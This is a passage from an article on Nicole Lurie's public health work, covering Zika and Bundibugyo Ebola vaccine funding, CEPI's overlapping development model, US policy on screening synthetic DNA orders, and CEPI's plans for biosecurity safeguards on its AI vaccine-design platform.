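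Zika vaccines and diagnostics needed much more money. President Obama asked Congress for about $1.9 billion in February. Congress approved $1.1 billion at the end of September, after a long dispute that was partly about funding for Planned Parenthood. In the meantime, HHS moved $589 million from other programs, most of it left over from Ebola, and in August it shifted another $81 million to keep vaccine work going at the NIH and BARDA. By the end of that month, CDC had spent most of the $222 million it had for the domestic Zika response.

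BARDA awarded its main vaccine contracts in September, including $43 million to Sanofi, about $20 million to Takeda and an initial $8 million to Moderna, then a little-known company working on messenger RNA. It also paid several companies to develop diagnostic tests. The NIH had started a Phase 1 trial of its own vaccine in August, but the trial meant to measure protection did not begin until March 2017. By then Zika had declined so far across the Americas that too few people were being infected to determine whether the vaccine worked.

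The delay in Congress does not explain all of this, because cases in Brazil peaked in early 2016, before any new vaccine could have been ready for a large trial. But Puerto Rico's epidemic peaked in August, and a faster start might have given researchers a better chance of running a trial there and in countries the virus reached later. Lurie later said that when the epidemic faded, the government took back money it had committed to Zika vaccines, which left manufacturers with losses and set back their other projects. Sanofi gave up its Zika vaccine in 2017, after BARDA cut its support.

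### CEPI and overlapping stages

Governments and foundations launched CEPI in January 2017, the month Lurie left office, with about $460 million. They did so mainly because the Ebola vaccines had gone years without funding for human trials. CEPI would pay for this work in advance and keep manufacturers and trial sites ready. Lurie joined as a strategic adviser to Hatchett, its chief executive, and led CEPI's response team during Covid-19. She is now its executive director for preparedness and response and its US director.

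In March 2020 Lurie, Hatchett and two CEPI colleagues, Melanie Saville and Jane Halton, described a faster way to develop vaccines in *Developing Covid-19 Vaccines at Pandemic Speed*, also in the New England Journal of Medicine. Normally, a company finishes each stage and studies the results before it pays for the next. This limits its losses, because most candidates fail and the later stages cost the most. Lurie and her colleagues argued that in a pandemic, developers should start several stages at once and build up manufacturing before they know whether the vaccine works.

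| Order | Usual sequence | Overlapping stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Design and animal tests | Design, animal tests and preparation for manufacturing |
| 2 | Phase 1 | Phase 1, with large-scale manufacturing starting |
| 3 | Phase 2 | Phases 2 and 3, with manufacturing and regulatory review under way |
| 4 | Phase 3 | Authorization, with doses ready to ship |
| 5 | Regulatory review | |
| 6 | Large-scale manufacturing | |

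The overlapping model saves developers the months they would have spent waiting between stages. They can still run every test, and regulators can still reject the vaccine at the end. Platform technologies make the approach safer because a company that has used the same method in earlier vaccines already knows a good deal about the method's side effects and how to manufacture vaccines with it.

The overlapping model can waste more vaccine than the usual sequence, because a company may have made millions of doses before the vaccine fails in Phase 3. Lurie and her colleagues thought companies would not take this risk alone, especially after their experience with Zika. They called for an international fund to cover development, manufacturing and delivery, and to protect companies from large losses. CEPI then estimated that developing up to three Covid-19 vaccines would cost at least $2 billion,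 excluding mass production.

Hatchett had credited BARDA's success to its mix of development money, a guaranteed market and technical help. CEPI provides money and technical help but relies on others, mainly Gavi, for the market. Gavi is an international alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries.

### Bundibugyo, 2026

On 15 May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the virus behind the West African epidemic. Scientists had known about Bundibugyo virus since 2007, but it had caused only two earlier outbreaks. Kelland and Geddes (2026) wrote in *From market failure to epidemic preparedness* that no vaccine against it was at an advanced stage. Many researchers doubted that Ervebo would protect well against a different species of virus.

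In *The Race to Develop an Ebola Bundibugyo Vaccine*, a September interview in Think Global Health, Lurie described how CEPI had responded. Its team was at work a few days before an international emergency was declared. Oxford University and Moderna could manufacture quickly and knew this family of viruses, but they lacked some of the animal data. CEPI asked them to collect it "in parallel instead of in sequence" with their other work. It also took the risk of having doses made before the animal studies or Phase 1 had finished. During Phase 1, CEPI and its partners designed a larger trial that could include several vaccines as they became ready, much as the 2013 article had recommended.

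CEPI awarded money to its first three developers within two weeks of the emergency declaration. It initially committed about $62 million, while Gavi set aside $40 million to create a market, according to Michigan Public's *What will it take to get a vaccine for the Ebola strain* (2026). CEPI now supports five candidates:

- **Oxford and the Serum Institute of India** use a harmless chimpanzee virus to carry instructions for making a Bundibugyo surface protein. The same method produced the Oxford–AstraZeneca Covid-19 vaccine.
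- **Moderna** delivers similar instructions as messenger RNA, packed in tiny fat particles. CEPI is providing up to $58.5 million, Xinhua's *Uganda launches Africa's 1st trial of mRNA vaccine against Bundibugyo Ebola* (2026) reported.
- **IAVI**, a nonprofit vaccine developer, was the third of the original partners.
- **Public Health Vaccines**, an American company, received $1.9 million.
- **Minapharm**, an Egyptian company, will receive up to $16.5 million for a vaccine based on a weakened poxvirus. In CEPI's *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials* (2026), CEPI said it aimed to get at least two Bundibugyo vaccines authorized.

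The early stages were much faster than in 2014. According to *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026), the first volunteers got an experimental vaccine 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time it took in West Africa. The Serum Institute needed only 14 days to make enough active ingredient for the first trials. Lurie and Kelland were writing for CEPI while it was raising money, but the comparison is fair. If anything, it understates the improvement, since the 2014 candidates were further along when that epidemic began.

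Some of the speed came from WHO, which declared an emergency 12 days after it received the first reports, compared with 138 days in 2014. CEPI also missed its main target, the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have a vaccine ready for approval within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Lurie and Kelland acknowledged in August that the extra speed had not changed the course of the epidemic.

The large trial, called Tumaini ("hope" in Swahili), began in October with Ervebo. Congo's national biomedical research institute and the University of Antwerp lead it, and CEPI provides funding and technical support. Like the Guinea trial, it enrolls the contacts of confirmed patients. The Oxford vaccine joined on 30 November, becoming the first Bundibugyo-specific vaccine to enter an efficacy trial (CEPI, *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC*, 2026). Moderna's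 vaccine had reached the country and was due to be added later. It is also in a separate Phase 1 trial in Uganda, which started in late November and will include children as young as one.

This time researchers have enough cases. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported 5,794 confirmed cases by 26 August. A later WHO update put the total at 12,550, including 6,209 deaths, by 2 December. New cases averaged about 69 a day between those dates, and 44 health zones still had active transmission. The epidemic is now the second largest outbreak of Ebola disease on record.

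The harder task is finding the people to vaccinate. Health workers have been following up 79 to 84 percent of known contacts each week, below the 95 percent target, and worsening insecurity, displacement and fear hinder their work. Contacts who aren't found can't join the trial, and if the vaccine succeeds, they can't get it in time. Faster manufacturing does not help with this. The 2010 review left much the same gap when it set aside surveillance and distribution.

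If one of the vaccines works, supply should come quickly because the Serum Institute has already made about 620,000 doses. Cullinan (2026) reported in *Gavi Deals Secures Access To Ebola Bundibugyo Candidate Vaccine* that Gavi has agreed to buy up to 1.5 million doses of the Oxford vaccine if it passes its trial and wins approval. Results are due in early 2027. If the vaccine fails, Gavi will not have to buy any doses, so the loss on the existing ones should fall mainly on CEPI's donors and the manufacturer.

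CEPI has to raise money for this work while asking donors to fund its next five-year program, CEPI 3.0, which starts in 2027. In August, Lurie and Kelland put the emergency need at $128 million and warned that late-stage trials would face delays without it. In September, Ethiopia, Norway and the United Kingdom pledged $240 million for CEPI 3.0, and CEPI was seeking another $2.5 billion (CEPI, 2026). "We don't want them competing with one another," Lurie told Think Global Health about the two appeals. They already compete to some extent, because CEPI is paying for part of the Bundibugyo program out of core funds that it needs to prepare for other diseases. The European Commission, the US State Department and other donors have also contributed to the program.

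## Screening orders for synthetic DNA, and statements on biotechnology risk

Lurie's office also led an effort to make biological attacks harder to carry out, by advising companies that manufacture DNA to check who was ordering it and what they were ordering.

Biologists use synthetic DNA to study genes and develop treatments. A laboratory sends a sequence to a supplier, which builds the molecule and ships it. Suppliers can make pieces long enough for scientists to assemble into whole genes, and even complete bacterial and viral genomes.

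This left a gap in the rules on dangerous organisms. US law restricts who may possess, use or transfer a select agent, a pathogen or toxin that could severely threaten people, animals or crops. Anyone who wanted one used to need a natural sample or a laboratory willing to share. But scientists have published the genetic sequences of many pathogens, so someone without permission to hold a select agent could try to have its DNA made instead. The rules already covered some synthetic DNA, including any that could produce an infectious form of a listed virus. A supplier that didn't check what it was making could easily break these rules without knowing it, though.

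### The draft and the final text

Work on screening orders for synthetic DNA began before Lurie's tenure. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government, submitted a report on the issue in March 2007, and federal agencies then agreed to help suppliers set up a screening system. White House staff convened an interagency working group, and ASPR led the drafting of guidance. HHS published the draft, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers*, on 27 November 2009, four months after Lurie took office and during the H1N1 vaccine shortage.

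The public had 60 days to comment, and HHS received 22 responses. One was a summary of a meeting that the American Association for the Advancement of Science held in January 2010 to collect the views of scientists and others. HHS published the final text, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA*, on 13 October 2010.

In HHS's news release that day, *Federal Guidance Helps Protect against Misuse of Synthetic DNA* (2010), Lurie welcomed the guidance as a way to help ensure that synthetic DNA would "promote, not threaten, public health." She also said that it recognized the precautions companies had already taken and sought to "minimize negative impacts on research and business." HHS had indeed designed the guidance to fit suppliers' existing procedures at little extra cost.

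### What happened to an order

Under the guidance, an American company that received a gene order from a university researcher in 2011 should have checked both the customer and the sequence. HHS had wanted companies to check the customer first, but commenters said it made no difference which came first as long as companies did both, and HHS agreed.

To screen the customer, the company would take the researcher's name, addresses and institution. It would check the name against lists of people and organizations that the Treasury, State and Commerce departments had barred from certain kinds of business. It would also watch for warning signs, such as a buyer who was evasive about their identity, had no apparent need for DNA or wanted the package mislabeled.

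Next, the company would compare the sequence with GenBank, a public database of known genetic sequences. HHS recommended a "best match" method, in which software divides a long order into overlapping segments and finds the closest known sequence for each one. If the closest sequence belongs to a select agent, the order is a "hit." Because different DNA sequences can encode the same protein, the company would also compare the resulting proteins.

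A hit only prompted more questions, since a select agent has many harmless genes and plenty of scientists study these agents legitimately. The company would ask what the DNA was for and who would use it. It would then confirm the answers with someone at the university, such as the biological safety officer or the head of the laboratory. If the customer had no institution, the company would look for past publications, and if there were none, it would ask for references.

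If the company still had doubts, HHS advised it to call the nearest FBI field office, which has a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction. An order that legally counted as a select agent also needed government approval before shipment, and foreign orders could require an export license. Companies were to keep their records for at least eight years, the time limit for prosecuting someone who possesses a biological agent without good reason.

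### The disputed choices

In the draft, HHS had advised companies to screen orders of at least 200 base pairs, the paired units that make up double-stranded DNA. Some commenters thought this minimum too short to be practical and suggested 1,000. More said that 200 had no scientific basis and that most companies already screened every order. HHS agreed with the larger group and dropped the minimum, but companies would still compare longer orders in segments of 200 base pairs.

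HHS did not extend the guidance to short single-stranded DNA, although a few commenters wanted it to. It replied that it was still easier to make a dangerous organism from double-stranded DNA, and that screening would probably be a significant burden for companies selling single strands. It promised to keep reviewing the question as the technology developed.

The hardest question was which sequences to look for. Several commenters pointed out that a gene can be dangerous without being unique to a select agent. Some wanted a database of harmful genes, and others wanted staff to examine every close match instead of only the closest. HHS accepted that such genes could be a concern but rejected both proposals as a general standard. It argued that scientists did not know enough about what makes a microbe harmful to write clear criteria, and that companies could not screen consistently without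 them.

The select agent list was well defined, already had legal force and came up for review every two years. HHS also saw a risk in flagging too many sequences. Related species share many genes for basic cell functions, and screeners who had to review them all might overlook the few sequences that mattered.

Best match was a reasonable standard in 2010 because companies could apply it with free public tools and did not have to decide for themselves how similar two sequences had to be. HHS also let them use stricter methods, as some already did. But best match tied the minimum standard to a list of known organisms, so it gave less protection against anything not on the list.

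Compliance with the guidance was voluntary, except for companies' existing duties under the select agent and export rules. HHS wanted a standard that was cheap to adopt and foreign suppliers could also follow. But screening costs money, so a company that skips it can undercut one that doesn't. HHS could praise the responsible companies, as Lurie did, but the guidance gave it no new power over the others.

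Some of the smaller changes also favored suppliers and their customers. HHS deleted unusually large or repeated orders from its list of warning signs after companies and customers said these were routine. It refused to create an appeals process for rejected customers because suppliers could already turn down an order for many reasons. But it broadened the guidance to address all suppliers instead of only commercial ones.

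### From advice to a condition of funding

HHS had promised to review the guidance regularly but did not publish a revision until 2023, more than six years after Lurie left office. In the meantime, companies turned the advice into industry standards and updated them in 2017, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The 2023 guidance was still voluntary. According to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, HHS extended its advice to customers who pass synthetic DNA on to others and to benchtop synthesizers, which let a laboratory make its own DNA.

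Research funding created the first real pressure to screen orders. President Biden's executive order on artificial intelligence directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to act on DNA screening, and OSTP issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* in 2024. Scientists with federal life sciences funding would have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from suppliers that followed the framework.

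OSTP kept the best-match method at first. Rutgers University told its researchers that from 13 October 2026 the definition of a dangerous sequence would include sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they came from unregulated organisms. Commenters had asked HHS for a very similar definition in 2010. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, suppliers could still choose their own screening software, though they were supposed to apply federal technical standards where these existed.

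On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, as noted in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. He also asked for legislative proposals within 180 days. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed that request in ARI's *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), because it wanted Congress to extend screening beyond federally funded research. The administration missed its deadline for a new framework by 15 months. In June 2026, while suppliers were still waiting for the new framework, researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

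The White House issued a replacement on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security group, explained the new policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Federally funded researchers will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA or RNA. Under the earlier rules, suppliers had largely vouched for themselves. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems, try to defeat them, and maintain the list of sequences they must catch.

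Benchtop synthesizers will have to block any job that an approved screening system has not cleared, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years, and a violation can count against their whole institution.

As of December 2026 the policy is in place, but most of its effect is still to come because the government is phasing it in until October 2027. It does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so a supplier that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Under the voluntary guidance of 2010, this weakness affected the whole market. White House officials acknowledged the problem in the policy's preamble, noting that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards.

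Biosecurity experts mostly welcomed the change, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal Science. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expected the policy to make misuse harder, though he found some key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy covers only newly made benchtop machines, while many older ones remain in use.

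Congress could close the gap for private customers. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, deal with screening, and major American suppliers have endorsed legislation for the whole US market. NTI wants lawmakers to merge the bills and pass the result early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. Foreign suppliers would be harder to reach, but Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argued that many might adopt screening anyway to keep access to American customers.

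Gronvall also said that screening is only one of the tools the country needs, and called for more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness. HHS, rather than Lurie personally, had already cited synthetic biology in the 2010 countermeasures review as a reason to prepare for unknown threats. Screening can make an attack harder, and a vaccine made quickly can limit the damage if screening fails.

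### CEPI's strategy and AI tools

CEPI, Lurie's later employer, funds vaccine research that involves dangerous pathogens. In its *Biosecurity Strategy* (2024), CEPI said it had a critical responsibility not to cause the next epidemic through an accident or misuse in work it had funded. The strategy does not name Lurie, and the statement should be attributed to CEPI rather than to her. Richard Hatchett wrote the foreword, and outside advisers helped shape the strategy.

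By September 2024 CEPI had a research portfolio of about $3.1 billion in more than 50 countries, where the quality of oversight varied widely. Fewer than 6 percent of countries oversee dual-use research, which has a legitimate purpose but could also be used to cause harm. CEPI therefore planned to examine risks more closely before and after awarding money, and to encourage other funders to do the same. It also planned to help its partner laboratories adopt international safety standards and to support safer research methods. It wanted to keep new requirements from shutting out scientists in poorer countries.

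CEPI was hopeful about what artificial intelligence could do for vaccine development, but it warned that AI design tools were making controls based on lists of pathogens obsolete, because the tools can produce biological molecules whose genetic sequences do not exist in nature. It said the world should move toward judging a sequence by its function. Critics of the 2010 guidance had wanted to move in that direction, and HHS had replied that the science was not ready. In 2024, CEPI still expected the change to be difficult.

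CEPI now has to apply these ideas to its own AI system. *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, by Sarah Carter and Mats Olsen, described a planned platform that would combine data and tools for the whole process, from spotting a new pathogen to designing a vaccine and applying for approval. The platform would be able to plan and carry out multi-step tasks. Carter is a biosecurity consultant at CEPI, and Olsen is in charge of access to the platform.

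The main safeguard is tiered access, which will require stricter identity and background checks for users who want riskier data or tools. CEPI also plans to assess the AI models it includes and protect the data against theft, and it may add a separate AI agent to monitor the system and flag suspicious activity. RAND, where Lurie worked before she became ASPR, is helping CEPI identify how someone might misuse the platform and decide which safeguards matter most. Sentinel Bio, a philanthropy, is a partner in the wider safety work.

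Most of this is still a plan. Technical development is only beginning, and CEPI expects the details to change. Tiered access raises a problem that DNA suppliers already know. A supplier can call the safety officer at a large university, but will find it harder to check a scientist at a small institute with few publications, who may be working where the next outbreak starts. Participants at a March 2026 workshop in Nairobi, which CEPI held with WHO's African regional office, wanted decisions about trusted users to account for local circumstances. CEPI intends to set clear criteria for each level of access in advance. This matters for speed as well as fairness, because a researcher who waits weeks for approval during an outbreak will lose much of the 100 days that CEPI allows for making a vaccine.
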